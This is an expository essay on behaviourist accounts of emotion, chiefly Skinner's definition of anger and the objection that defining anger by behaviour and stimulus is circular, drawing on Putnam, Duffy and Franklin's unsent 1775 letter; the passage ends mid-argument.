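# Behaviour as evidence of emotion, and the circularity objection to defining anger by behaviour and stimulus

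## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to follow the dispute

Behaviourism is a family of views in psychology and philosophy that centre the study of mind on what people and animals observably do rather than on what goes on inside them. Its best-known advocate, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–90), extended it to the emotions and defined anger by the behaviour that certain conditions strengthen. Critics reply that this definition is circular, because it identifies angry behaviour only by the conditions and identifies those conditions only by the behaviour. The dispute involves two questions that people easily confuse, namely whether behaviour can define an emotion and whether it can be evidence of one.

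On 5 July 1775 Benjamin Franklin wrote a letter to William Strahan, an English printer and Member of Parliament who had been his friend for many years. Strahan had voted with the majority that proclaimed the American colonists rebels. "You have begun to burn our Towns and murder our People," Franklin wrote, in the text reprinted by the teaching site America in Class, and he closed by telling Strahan that they were now enemies. He never sent the letter, according to *You Are Now My Enemy*, a Library of Congress page on the manuscript. Almost anyone who reads the letter today will say that Franklin was angry when he wrote it.

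The reader bases that judgement on the words of the letter, a rough knowledge of what had happened (towns were on fire, and a friend had voted with the other side), and a lifetime's experience of how people write when they have a grievance and when they don't. The reader can't see Franklin's face or take his pulse. Some of the words are not evidence of his feelings. The letter ends "I am, Yours", a stock formula that nobody takes for a sign of affection.

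Skinner emphasised such cases in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; put online by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). He observed that ordinary people will say the writer of a letter must have been angry without knowing anything about his blood vessels or the set of his jaw. A man walking down a dark street with a companion knows that she is afraid without seeing her turn pale. Yet the scientists of Skinner's day, who concentrated on glands, smooth muscles and facial expressions, were not sure they could tell even anger from fear. He concluded that ordinary people must have some way of identifying emotions that the scientists had overlooked.

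### Three claims about anger and behaviour

Someone who says that Franklin's letter shows anger might be making any of three claims. The *defining claim* is that being angry consists in behaving, or tending to behave, in ways like this, and that the word "anger" refers to nothing further. The weaker *evidence claim* is that the letter gives a reader good reason to think that Franklin was angry, whatever anger may turn out to be. The *causal claim* is that anger made him write as he did.

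Hardly anyone disputes the evidence claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* cites the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, for whom a behaviourist in the loose sense is anybody who insists on checking hypotheses about the mind against behaviour. The entry describes this attitude as unexciting, and psychologists arguably cannot avoid it. The step from there to the defining claim is short, but it needs an argument to support it. The entry also explains why people take that step. Children learn words like "believe" and "desire" in close connection with how people act, which makes it tempting to conclude that having a mind just consists in tendencies to act.

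Putnam (1957), in *Psychological Concepts, Explication, and Ordinary Language*, rejected the claim that behaviour defines anger. He considered, in effect, the sentence "Jones shows all the symptoms of anger, but perhaps he is not really angry." If behaviour defines anger, that sentence is nonsense, provided that Jones really has all the symptoms and nothing in his conduct points the other way. Putnam thought it made perfectly good sense, and he compared anger with polio. Suppose doctors are fairly sure that a virus causes polio but do not yet know which one. By "polio" they mean the disease that this unidentified virus causes. Once the virus is found, a patient who had every symptom may turn out never to have had polio, even though the symptoms were good evidence of it. Putnam proposed to treat anger in the same way, as a brain state that nobody can yet define and that causes the flushed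 face and the angry words.

In a later paper, *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) added that doctors had in fact talked this way. When they discovered the virus, they said that certain earlier cases with all the symptoms had not been polio, not that the word had changed its meaning. From the case of pain, he drew the general moral that causes are not "logical constructions out of their effects", meaning that a statement about a cause is not shorthand for a set of statements about its effects.

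The same distinction applies to the letter. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Franklin, a practised writer and politician, composed the draft in perfect calm to show to colleagues who doubted his loyalty. The words would be the same, and a reader who inferred anger would have reasoned sensibly but been wrong. Someone who accepts that this could happen can still treat letters as evidence of anger while denying that anger consists in writing them.

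But a defender of the defining claim has a serious answer, which is that no sensible version of the claim rests on a single act. Putnam himself listed two amendments a careful defender would make. One adds the rest of the person's behaviour, including what he does later, so that pretence comes to light. The other adds dispositions.

A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, and it may exist without ever showing. The standard example is from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose views the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* sets out. A glass breaks when a stone hits it because it is brittle. Calling it brittle means that it would break if something struck it, which is true even if it sits in its box for a century. Ryle added that the dispositions which interest us in people are tendencies to do many different kinds of thing. Skinner,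 who speaks of "predispositions", also allows that an angry man may never do what he is disposed to do. The unsent letter is therefore consistent with the defining claim. The calm Franklin presumably would not have snubbed Strahan in the street or enjoyed hearing of his losses. He lacked the tendencies, so by the amended definition he was not angry.

Putnam also rejected the amended version. He thought that no collection of truths about behaviour, including "if-then" truths, guarantees that a person is angry. This claim is the main point of disagreement, and the example of the calm Franklin does not settle it, because it shows only that one letter does not guarantee anger.

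The causal claim comes most naturally in conversation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* also makes it, describing an emotion, understood as a state, as a mental state that interacts with other mental states and causes certain behaviours. But the causal claim is hard to reconcile with the defining claim. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, gives the example of Brad, who makes jealous scenes on very little provocation. We would ordinarily guess that the cause is jealousy and not, say, rehearsals for a play. If Brad's jealousy simply is his tendency to make such scenes, it cannot also cause that tendency, because nothing causes itself. Braddon-Mitchell regards this as the most telling objection to the view that talk about the mind is talk about behaviour.

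Skinner accepted the consequence and gave up the causal claim. He called the emotions "excellent examples" of fictional causes. If "he is thirsty" means only that he has a tendency to drink, then "he drinks because he is thirsty" does not give a cause for his drinking. Skinner took the same view of anger. He wrote in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, in a sentence the B. F. Skinner Foundation posted in 2021, that a person "acts and feels angry for a common reason".

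Someone who gives up the claim that emotion causes behaviour can still hold that behaviour is evidence of emotion. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm but does not cause it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. If the same events made Franklin write bitterly and feel angry, his letter is evidence of his anger even though the anger did not cause him to write it.

### Why the stimulus has to come in

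Someone who wants to define anger by behaviour might start by listing things that angry people do. This list fails because people can behave the same way for different reasons. They may weep from grief or joy, and someone may hit another person in anger or in a boxing match with no ill will. We can't distinguish these cases by describing the movement alone, however exactly we do it.

The body's smaller responses do not identify an emotion either. Skinner noted that heavy exercise also causes sweating and a racing pulse, and that a cold wind can cause goose bumps. Actors can reproduce emotional expressions on demand, and ways of laughing and crying out in pain vary to some extent between cultures. He thought researchers had failed to find a set of expressions unique to each emotion.

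In Skinner's most useful example, which involves no emotional expression, a man neglects his business, either because it is failing and he is sick with worry or because he has fallen in love and thinks of nothing else. The neglect may look much the same in both cases, but Skinner distinguishes them by the circumstances that produce it. He treats idleness in the same way. A writer who stops writing after publishers have rejected one manuscript after another may resemble a writer who is idle for some other reason, but their histories differ. Skinner extends the point to words such as "aggressive" and "friendly", which seem to describe a quality of the behaviour itself but, in his opinion, refer to the conditions that control it.

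Franklin's letter supports him at least this far. If a schoolgirl copied it word for word for a history lesson, nobody would infer that she was angry with Strahan, though the behaviour on the page would be the same and only the circumstances would differ.

So the definition needs a *stimulus*, something in the surroundings that acts on the person, as well as a response. The stimulus alone is not enough either. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one employee may react to losing his job with anger and another with joy, so a list of typically annoying events would misclassify the second man. A behavioural definition of anger therefore has to take the form "behaviour of this kind under conditions of that kind". Whoever proposes one must say which conditions count and how to recognise them, and critics think this is where the definition becomes circular.

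### Operants, reinforcers and circles

Skinner built his account of emotion from ideas in his work on learning. *Operant behaviour* is behaviour whose frequency depends on its past consequences. For example, Skinner remarks that someone who has lost the pen he kept in his pocket reaches for it less and less often. A reflex is set off by a stimulus. An onion makes the eyes water whether or not this has ever done any good. If someone's cheeks redden as he writes a furious letter, the writing is operant behaviour and the reddening is a reflex.

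In the laboratory, Skinner gave a hungry pigeon food whenever it raised its head above a certain height, and the pigeon came to do so more often. Each such movement is a response, and the whole class of them is the operant. A movement belongs to the class because of a physical fact, the height of the head, which a photocell could record.

The food in this experiment is a *reinforcer*, a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more likely to occur again. When a person telephones a friend, the friend's answer is a reinforcer, and someone who never gets an answer eventually stops calling. Skinner calls this decline extinction. Reinforcement can add something, such as food, or remove something, such as a loud noise. Skinner calls the noise a negative reinforcer, where "negative" refers only to the removal. Behaviour that stops the noise becomes more frequent, just as behaviour that brings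 food does.

According to Skinner, the only way to tell whether an event is a reinforcer is to test it directly. An experimenter counts how often the animal makes some response, arranges for the event to follow that response, and counts again. People usually guess instead, by asking what would work on themselves, and Skinner warns that such guesses are frequently wrong.

This test bears on circularity. A *circular definition* explains two terms only through each other, so nobody can apply either one without already knowing how to apply the other. If a dictionary defines "thrifty" as "not wasteful" and "wasteful" as "not thrifty", a reader who knows neither word can't learn what either means. The remedy is *independent identification*, a way of telling that one thing is present without first deciding whether the other is.

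Some definitions look circular but aren't. Putnam recalls how Whitehead and Russell, in their work on the foundations of mathematics, identified the number one with the set of all one-membered sets. The word "one" seems to appear on both sides, but they defined "one-membered set" without using any number word. Roughly, a set is one-membered if it has a member and everything in it is identical with that member. Anyone can check that condition before they know what the number one is.

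Skinner thought, for a similar reason, that his definition of reinforcers was not circular. It sorts events by their effects, which an experimenter can observe. He conceded that it would be circular to go on and say that food strengthens a response *because* it is reinforcing, when "reinforcing" means only that it strengthens responses.

That last fault is circular explanation, which differs from circular definition. An explanation is circular when the supposed cause only restates the fact to be explained, as in "he plays well because he has musical ability". Skinner accused much of ordinary psychology of circular explanation, while his critics accuse him of circular definition. A definition can have one fault without the other, so defending Skinner against one charge does not automatically answer the other.

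### Three kinds of behaviourism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three views that are often simply called "behaviourism". *Methodological behaviourism* is the rule that psychologists should study only what observers can see and record. *Analytical* (or *logical*) *behaviourism* is a theory of meaning on which words such as "angry" and "believes" stand for tendencies to behave. *Radical behaviourism*, Skinner's view, is that private events such as toothaches and silent thoughts exist but do not cause behaviour independently of the environment.

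A methodological behaviourist can believe that Franklin was seething inside but decline to study it. An analytical behaviourist denies that there is any such further fact. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed that "Paul has a toothache" abbreviates a series of statements about Paul's weeping, his gestures and his answer when someone asks what the matter is. Hempel later abandoned this programme.

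Skinner is harder to place, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds all three strands in him. It says that he followed the analytical one "at least loosely", by paraphrasing mental words he could not get rid of. In his remarks on anger, he therefore partly describes what ordinary people mean and partly proposes what scientists should mean. He warned that the layman's vocabulary might not survive scientific study unchanged. An example of ordinary usage that contradicts him counts against the description but may not count against the proposal.

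Skinner held that a private event, such as an inflamed tooth, differs from a public one, such as a hot stove, mainly in how many people it can affect. His objection to inner states was "not that they do not exist" but that they are not relevant to explaining behaviour by its outside causes. He described a chain of three links: something outside acts on an organism (it is deprived of water), an inner condition follows (thirst), and then the organism behaves (it drinks). If each link reliably produces the next, a scientist can relate drinking directly to the lack of water. Skinner granted that direct information about the middle link would be valuable, even preferable, because it would let a scientist predict the drinking without knowing the animal's history, but he thought such information was seldom, if ever, available.

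## Skinner's account of anger

In chapter 10 of *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner applied this chain to the emotions. If someone insults a man and he gets angry and hits out, most people would say that the insult caused the anger and the anger caused the blow. Skinner wanted to relate the blow directly to the insult and to stop treating the anger as a cause. He was willing to use the word "anger" only for the change that certain events make in what a person is likely to do.

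Many people took the middle link to be a feeling that the insult produces and that drives the man to act. Others looked for it in the body. The American psychologist William James and the Danish physician C. G. Lange had argued that we feel "angry because we strike", rather than the reverse. On their theory, what a person feels in emotion is part of his emotional behaviour. Skinner thought the theory had encouraged the study of bodily changes such as blushing and sweating, and had to some extent identified the feeling with them.

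Skinner objected to treating bodily changes as the middle link between stimulus and behaviour because they do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another. His example was the lie detector, which records the responses of glands and smooth muscles when someone does something that has got him into trouble before. Skinner pointed out that this is not the same as detecting dishonesty.

He had made the point more sharply in his first book, *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938; online edition, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2016). A child weeps when he bruises his shin or gets a cinder in his eye, but nearly everyone calls only the first weeping emotional. The tears do not explain the difference, and Skinner knew of no satisfactory criterion for it. He doubted that any gland or muscle works only in emotion.

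### What ordinary people notice

In Skinner's view, ordinary people notice what a person has become likely to do, which the scientists had overlooked. An angry man is more likely to strike, insult or otherwise injure someone, and less likely to help, comfort or make love. A man in love shows roughly the opposite pattern. A frightened man tends to run away, hide or cover his eyes and ears, and is less willing to go into unfamiliar places.

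Each of these descriptions includes things the person has become less likely to do, which makes it more discriminating than a list of typical acts. A boxer who hits his opponent without ill will may readily help him up afterwards, but an angry man is less likely to.

Emotions also differ in how much of a person's behaviour they affect. Joy and sorrow affect all of it. Skinner thought that anger and fear probably do too, but that they especially affect responses to a particular object, such as the person one is angry with. Embarrassment and amusement may affect only a small part of a person's behaviour.

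Skinner advised psychologists to prefer adjectives to nouns. They can describe how an angry man differs from a calm one, just as they can describe how a hungry animal differs from a fed one, without supposing that there is a thing called anger inside him. He allowed that phrases such as "in anger" suggest a state, but called it a conceptual one. Someone who says that a man is in this state is describing how strong certain of his responses are at present, given what has happened to him, rather than a feeling or a condition of his nerves.

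Skinner treated moods and temperaments in a similar way. A man with a "mean disposition" need not be injuring anyone, or even be inclined to at the moment, but a small provocation will readily make him inclined to. Skinner called this a second-order probability, meaning the probability that a given circumstance will raise the probability of a given response. Brad, who makes jealous scenes on very little provocation in Braddon-Mitchell's example, has a disposition of this kind. Skinner would say that the provocation causes the scene and that "jealous" describes how little provocation it takes.

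### Damage as a reinforcer

Striking, insulting and slamming a door use different muscles and look different. Skinner argued that they become more likely together in anger because they have a common consequence, damage to a person or an object. In his account, damage to another reinforces an angry organism just as food reinforces a hungry one. A hungry man exclaims "Good!" when his dinner arrives, and an angry man does the same when something bad happens to his opponent.

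If damage is a reinforcer for an angry person, as Skinner's comparison implies, then anything he does that causes damage should become more likely when he is angry again, even if he had never done it in anger before. The group of angry responses can therefore grow.

Skinner described how angry behaviour might develop in childhood. In some species, biting, striking and clawing apparently become stronger in anger before the animal could have learned them. He attributed this to evolution, since such behaviour often helps an animal compete with others. Suppose that an angry child, without having learned to, bites or hits another child, who cries or runs away. These reactions then reinforce other behaviour that produces them, such as teasing, taking toys, wrecking what the other child has made and calling him names. Skinner thought that this other behaviour could hardly be innate. By the time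 he grows up, the child has learned many wounding remarks, which become more likely in the same circumstances as the blows.

Skinner's account therefore readily includes Franklin's letter, which tells an old friend that he is now an enemy. Franklin had to learn which words hurt, and on Skinner's view such words belong with biting and kicking because of their effect on the recipient. A theory that identified anger with a flushed face and a set jaw would have no comparable reason to count the letter as angry.

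The idea of damage as a reinforcer is the most original part of the chapter, and experiments could refute it. An experimenter could make a harmless response produce signs of damage, then see whether animals make that response more often after restraint or some other provocation. Skinner cited no such experiment in the chapter. He offered the child and the exclaiming man as familiar observations, and said only that a common consequence explains "in part" why the responses go together.

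### The definition and the employee

The other half of the definition is what sets the emotion off. Skinner called an event or treatment that changes the strength of a group of responses an *emotional operation*. A sudden loud noise often produces fear. Holding someone down, or otherwise interfering with what he is doing, may produce rage. Withholding a reinforcer he is used to getting produces a kind of rage called frustration. According to Skinner, psychologists discover such operations by looking for them, just as they discover the causes of anything else.

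He then defined an emotion as a "state of strength or weakness in one or more responses" that several different operations can each bring about. Anger therefore needs no unique cause, since either restraint or a withheld reward might produce it. Skinner prefaced the definition with "insofar as we wish to do so". He thought that psychologists could distinguish as many emotions as they liked, and he doubted that even anger would turn out to be a single class. He cared about the relation between a particular operation and its effects, and he thought that a scientist who had stated that relation had left out nothing important.

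His worked example is an employee who gets mad when someone criticises his work. Skinner listed three kinds of effect:

1. The employee's reflexes change. He turns red, his palms sweat and, if anyone is in a position to check, he stops digesting his lunch.
2. His face takes on an expression that people recognise as angry.
3. His operant behaviour changes. He tends to slam doors, kick the cat, speak curtly to his fellow workers and get into fights, and he watches a street fight or a boxing match with special interest.

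For Skinner, the reflexes add characteristic detail but may not help anyone tell one emotion from another. The operant behaviour is more informative because its different forms all involve damage. The employee who watches a boxing match harms nobody, and his movements do not resemble kicking a cat. Skinner groups the two together because someone or something gets hurt in both cases, and seeing this is reinforcing to an angry man. Nothing on the list is aimed specifically at the critic, and the cat and the doors had no part in the criticism, as one would expect if damage of almost any kind is reinforcing.

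Skinner used the phrase "total emotion" for the whole effect of the criticism on the employee's behaviour. He added "if this is of any importance", an understandable doubt, because a complete statement of the effect would be enormous. He illustrated this with a man who is terrified of dead birds. When the man comes upon one unexpectedly, he turns pale, sweats and calls for somebody to take it away. He also eats more slowly or stops eating, loses interest in what he was doing, jokes less and jumps at noises, and he may mistake an old hat on the ground for another bird. Skinner concluded that a full account of the phobia would require a description of everything the man does. The same must be true of the employee. People who call him angry have seen only a small part of the change they are summarising, and he may never carry out the more violent acts he has become disposed to perform.

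### From 1938 to 1953

Much of this was already in *The Behavior of Organisms*. Skinner wrote there that emotion is not primarily a kind of response but "a state of strength", comparable with a drive such as hunger. He illustrated this with an experiment in which Bousfield and Sherif fed hungry chickens and guinea pigs, fired a shot soon after the animals had begun to eat, and measured how long each took to start eating again. The shot would also have startled the animals and altered their pulse and blood pressure, but Skinner did not regard either effect as distinctive of emotion. He considered the shot an emotional stimulus because it interrupted eating, so he identified the emotion by a change in something the animal was already doing.

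Skinner admitted that the distinction between drive and emotion is slight. When a female rat looks after her young, people speak of a maternal drive. If she kills them for food, people speak of a different drive. If someone moves her into strange and disturbing quarters and she kills her young without eating them, people say she acted emotionally. Skinner maintained that only the operation distinguishes the emotional killing from the other cases, because the effect on behaviour is of the same sort. His own description suggests that the behaviour differs too, since the emotional rat leaves the bodies uneaten. But the example shows how heavily he relied on the operation to distinguish emotion from drive.

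Skinner's 1938 book also describes an angry man, whose behaviour is mild. He greets Skinner dully, shakes hands slowly and weakly, answers curtly and keeps out of the way if he can. Skinner called him angry because of these changes, not because of his blood pressure or adrenalin. But a man who was exhausted or in mourning might behave in much the same way. The angry man in Skinner's 1953 account is easier to tell from a tired one because he is likely to hit someone. The 1938 discussion of emotion does not mention damage, and Skinner said he had no experiments of his own on the subject to report.

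Da Silveira, Lopes and Pompermaier (2019), in *Usos do termo emoção na obra de B. F. Skinner*, traced the change in Skinner's account through twelve of his books. They searched for words containing "emot" and found 333 relevant uses, of which 36 per cent date from 1953 and 16 per cent from 1938. They concluded that his core idea, that an emotion is an immediate and temporary change in the strength of behaviour, stayed the same throughout. In 1938 Skinner described this as a change in the strength of reflexes. After he separated operant behaviour from reflexes, he counted both as parts of an emotion and emphasised the operant part.

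### Skinner's charge of circularity

Skinner's further reason for denying that anger causes angry behaviour was that such explanations are often circular. If we call the employee angry only because he slams doors, then "he slams doors because he is angry" just describes the door-slamming again. Skinner called an explanation "spurious" when the middle link in the chain is inferred from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

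In 1938 he had made the same point by quoting a joke from Molière. A candidate in medicine, asked why opium puts people to sleep, replies that it has a soporific virtue. Skinner took the quotation from the psychologist E. B. Holt and complained that Holt then made the same mistake by explaining behaviour through supposed workings of the nervous system that nobody had observed.

The charge applies only when the behaviour being explained is the sole evidence for its supposed inner cause. Skinner stated this condition in discussing the nervous system. Early physiologists inferred what the nerves must be doing from how people behaved. He thought these inferences were legitimate as theories, but that it was a mistake to use them to explain the same behaviour without independent evidence. He accused doctors in the First World War of this mistake when they attributed "shell shock" to damage that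 explosions had done to the nervous system, without direct evidence of the damage. An explanation by anger would therefore escape the charge if somebody could detect the anger in some other way. The argument shows that one common kind of explanation is empty, but it does not rule out that something inside an angry man causes what he does.

For that reason Skinner did not rely on circularity alone. He also argued that even if an inner state does cause behaviour, we still need to know what produces that state. If a man steals a loaf because he is hungry, we still have to ask what made him hungry, and that answer would be enough to explain the theft. A coach can get his team to play more aggressively by making the players angry at their opponents, but he has to know what will make them angry. A lawyer who angers a witness into saying what he would otherwise have kept back needs the same kind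 of knowledge. This is a good argument for studying the events that produce anger, but a weaker one for ignoring what happens between those events and the behaviour, since two players may hear the same pep talk and only one of them become angry. Skinner would have looked to their histories to explain the difference.

Skinner did allow emotions to be causes in one kind of case. A man whose business is failing may live for months under conditions that produce anxiety, and the anxiety includes reflexes in his gut that eventually give him an ulcer. Skinner thought it legitimate to say that the emotion caused the ulcer, because the emotion is a pattern of behaviour and the ulcer is a separate result of it. He would have said the same of a man who acts recklessly in an emotional state and cracks his skull. But he ruled out citing the emotion as the cause of the behaviour that makes it up. Da Silveira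 and colleagues explain why in terms of probability, arguing that it would be a logical error to say that the probability of a response causes the response.

### Whether Skinner kept to his own rule

Pérez-Almonacid (2019), in *A Non-mediational Approach to Emotions and Feelings*, restated Skinner's charge as the nominalist fallacy, the mistake of thinking that naming a thing explains it. When someone stays in bed for days and wants to see nobody, we call it depression. We then say that he stays in bed because he suffers from depression, though our evidence for the depression was that he stayed in bed. Pérez-Almonacid connected this with what he called the referentialist bias, the assumption that because "apple" stands for a thing on the table, "anger" must stand for a thing hidden under the skin. He borrowed an example from Ryle, in which a visitor tours the colleges, libraries and departments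 and then asks to see the university. The visitor has already seen everything there is to see and has misunderstood what kind of word "university" is.

Pérez-Almonacid found both mistakes in current research. One example he discussed was an experiment by Finucane (2011), who showed people a film scene that made them angry and then tested their attention, showing images from the scene at intervals during the test. They reported more anger than people in the control condition and responded faster. Finucane concluded that negative emotional states of high arousal sharpen selective attention. Pérez-Almonacid objected that anyone repeating the result would have to manipulate the film, not the anger, so the film is the cause worth investigating.

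That is Skinner's practical argument again, and it has some force. But the charge of circularity does not fit this experiment well. The participants had rated their own anger, so Finucane did not infer it from the fast reactions that it was meant to explain. A rating is a different piece of behaviour from a quick response in an attention test. Although one may doubt what such ratings measure, they are evidence of anger separate from the fast reactions, and the depression example has no such evidence.

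Pérez-Almonacid credited Skinner with avoiding both mistakes when he translated "angry" into a statement about what a man is likely to do, but found several places where Skinner slipped back into talk of inner states. In chapter X, for example, Skinner wrote of finding the variables "of which emotional states are a function" and said that restraint may "generate" rage. Pérez-Almonacid took this wording to treat rage as a separate event with its own causes.

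This is the least convincing of his examples. In the same chapter, Skinner defined an emotion as a state of strength in responses, and such a state can have causes without being an inner event. "Restraint generates rage" can mean just that holding a man down makes him more likely to hit out. Da Silveira and colleagues read Skinner this way, and added that even on his account nobody observes an emotional state directly. Observers infer it from unusual changes in how often and how forcefully a person acts, together with the typical reflexes.

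Pérez-Almonacid had a stronger case with a 1941 paper by Skinner and W. K. Estes. Estes and Skinner followed a tone with an electric shock until the tone alone made rats respond more slowly for food. They described anxiety as an emotional state and said that its size is "measured by its effect upon the strength of hunger-motivated behavior". By Skinner's definition, the slower responding is part of the anxiety, so it cannot also be an effect of it. Their statement makes sense only if the anxiety is the middle link, something further that slows the rats down.

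He also cited Skinner's later writings. In 1974 Skinner wrote that unpleasant circumstances change a person's behaviour and also produce "the condition felt as anxiety". This is consistent with Skinner's 1953 account because it does not make the feeling a cause, but it means that "anxiety" could refer to either the change in behaviour or the bodily condition that the person feels. In 1957 Skinner hoped that scientists might one day say precisely which events inside the body lead someone to say "I am depressed". For Pérez-Almonacid, this treats depression like a stone in a shoe, which other people cannot see but could find by taking the shoe off.

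His own remedy was to leave emotion words out of scientific explanations. A psychologist would use ordinary talk of anger only as a hint about which features of a situation to vary. For instance, an experimenter might have one person keep another from something he badly wants, and measure how strongly and for how long the second person reacts. Pérez-Almonacid listed twelve features that might matter, including who caused the event and whether the individual can alter it. Another is probability, which he defined as how certain the individual is that the event will happen. This certainty is a state of the individual rather than the event, so an experimenter who used it would again need a way to find out what state the subject is in.

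## The objection that the definition is circular

Skinner accused other psychologists of inferring an inner cause from the behaviour they wanted it to explain. Critics find a related fault in his own definition of anger. The passage most open to this criticism is his paragraph on damage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's online text of *Science and Human Behavior*. Skinner has just mentioned the responses that "define anger", and he identifies them by saying that damaging behaviour "is reinforced in anger" and that "the conditions which control anger" then come to control this behaviour too.

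That answer contains the word "anger" twice. Someone who did not yet know what anger was would have to watch angry people to see which of their responses are reinforced. To find angry people, he would look for the conditions that control anger. But he could recognise those conditions only by the angry responses that become strong under them, and he would not yet know which responses are angry.

If we leave out damage for the moment, the definition comes down to two lines:

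1. Angry behaviour is behaviour that receives reinforcement under angering conditions.
2. Angering conditions are conditions under which angry behaviour receives reinforcement.

These two lines are a reconstruction, and a slightly unfair one, because Skinner did not write them side by side and he also named particular conditions such as restraint. But taken alone, they are like the equations *x* = *y* and *y* = *x*, which are true of any number as long as *x* and *y* are the same. Hunger, for example, also satisfies both lines, so they don't distinguish it from anger. If "eating" replaces "angry behaviour" and "a day without food" replaces "angering conditions", the lines say that eating is reinforced after a day without food, and that a day without food is a condition under which eating is reinforced.

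Skinner often compared anger with hunger. He wrote that we can infer that a man is probably hungry from his history of deprivation, even if the man is unable to eat. In the same way, we can conclude that someone is probably angry if he has usually acted "in an angry fashion" on similar occasions. But an observer can establish deprivation with a clock, whereas to establish anger he has to know which of the man's past behaviour was angry and what makes the occasions similar. If the man has shouted at a referee, at a lawnmower that wouldn't start and at his brother for telling a joke, the obvious thing these occasions have in common is that they made him angry.

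### An emotion called grelling

An invented word shows the defect better than hunger does, because nobody already knows what it means. Suppose a psychologist announces that she has discovered an emotion called *grelling*. Grelling behaviour, she explains, is whatever behaviour grelling conditions strengthen, and grelling conditions are whatever conditions strengthen grelling behaviour. (She says "strengthen" so as to include reflexes, as Skinner's general definition of emotion does.)

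One of the psychologist's students decides that the condition is pollen in the air and the behaviour is sneezing. In people with hay fever this link is stable, probably more stable than the link between insults and blows, and it satisfies both halves of the definition. Another student decides that the condition is darkness and the behaviour is switching on lamps, and this pair satisfies the definition too. Nobody has yet mentioned an emotion, but neither student has misunderstood the definition, so the psychologist can't correct them without adding to it.

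Hay fever, like anger, changes a large group of responses, many of them learned. This answers a defender of Skinner who might object that a sneeze, unlike anger, is a single reflex. When the pollen is bad, the sufferer shuts the windows, turns down a picnic, works slowly and snaps at people who ask what the matter is. Some of these responses even have a common consequence, which is that he breathes in less pollen. A full account of them would be as long as one of Skinner's man who is terrified of dead birds.

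At least one published definition fails this test. The psychologist James Hillman quotes W. B. Webb's 1948 proposal to speak of emotion where responses could not be defined in terms of habit or drive and "were lawfully related to some measureable property of the stimulus". Hillman thought that the simplicity of such proposals answered the complaint that definitions by situation are too ambiguous and too wide. Webb's proposal is less ambiguous, but it is still too wide. Sneezing at pollen is neither a habit nor a drive, and it presumably increases with the concentration of pollen in the air, which a laboratory can measure, so hay fever would qualify as an emotion under the definition as Hillman quotes it.

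Webb's definition is not circular, because an experimenter can measure the stimulus and the response without using any emotion word. But a definition of anger must also pick out anger, and a non-circular definition can fail to do that.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, in *Behaviorism and emotion*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, complains that psychologists have misused a real word in much this way. In a typical "fear learning" experiment, a rat hears a tone before each electric shock and begins to freeze at the tone. Barrett objects that the brain circuits that control freezing are not fear circuits. She regards the research as an experiment on classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one stimulus signals another, and thinks the confusion became established in psychology during behaviourism. If the experimenters had written "grelling" instead of "fear", their measurements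 would have been the same, but readers would have been less likely to assume that the results applied to a woman walking down a dark street.

### Duffy on how emotions get their names

The American psychologist Elizabeth Duffy noticed part of the difficulty before Skinner published either of his accounts of anger. In *Emotion* (1934), she asked how her colleagues decided that a response was emotional. She found that the response sometimes "appears to get its name from the stimulus situation" and that the situation sometimes gets its name from the response.

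In the experiments of the day, psychologists counted a subject's reaction to a sudden loud noise or to the tipping of his chair as emotional, and his reaction to a problem they had set him as intellectual. Duffy thought that they usually classified reactions by the kind of stimulus, whatever the subject did, but made an exception for violent behaviour. If someone behaved violently in a situation conventionally called emotional, psychologists were certain that they were seeing an emotion, but in other circumstances they were likely to suspect illness or derangement. She also cited Knight Dunlap, who held that the various fears resemble one another only in how people perceive and think of the situations in which they arise.

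Duffy did not use the word "circular", and she was writing about emotion in general, not about anger. The practice she described need not be circular. Someone may call tears "tears of grief" because he sees them at a funeral, or call a remark an insult because the man who heard it hit the speaker. In each case he uses something he could observe to label something else. His reasoning is circular only if he works in both directions in a single case, calling the blow angry because the remark was an insult and the remark an insult because the blow was angry.

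Her remedy was more drastic than anything Skinner proposed. She examined the usual marks of emotion, such as bodily changes, intensity of reaction and disorganised behaviour, and concluded that each was a matter of degree and that nobody had stated the degree at which emotion begins. She therefore argued that psychologists should stop treating emotion as a separate kind of thing and look for dimensions on which they could measure all behaviour. She suggested two, only as examples. They were excitation, meaning how aroused the whole organism is, and inhibition, meaning how far it restrains its tendency to act. High excitation would produce intense behaviour, which would be uncoordinated if there was little inhibition and coordinated if inhibition was strong.

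An experimenter who could measure these dimensions would not need the word "angry", so no circularity could arise. But the experimenter also couldn't tell who was angry, since a tennis player at match point and a man keeping his temper might well get the same two scores. Duffy would not have minded, because she wanted to abandon categories such as anger, but her proposal doesn't help anyone who wants to define it.

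The philosopher William Lyons began his book *Emotion* with *Three classical theories of emotion* (1980), a chapter that discusses behaviourism, the feeling theory and psychoanalysis. He observed that behaviourist and psychoanalytic theories had dominated psychology, while theories of emotion as feeling or cognition had dominated philosophy. His own theory distinguishes emotions by how the person evaluates the situation, so it includes something besides the stimulus and the response.

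### Uninformative, empty or arbitrary

People who call Skinner's definition circular may have any of three complaints in mind, and he has a different answer to each.

They may mean that the definition is uninformative, since a visitor who knew every English word except "anger" could not learn it from the two lines. Some philosophers defend circular definitions, but only where people have some other way of applying the word, and the two lines don't provide one. Skinner could reply that he was not trying to teach anybody the word. He said that he used everyday terms "to refer to familiar observations", and he thought ordinary people classify emotions easily and fairly consistently. If so, his sentence about damage is a conjecture about people we can already recognise as angry, which makes it neither circular nor a definition. Whatever we use to recognise those people determines what "anger"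 refers to, and Skinner still has to tell us what we use.

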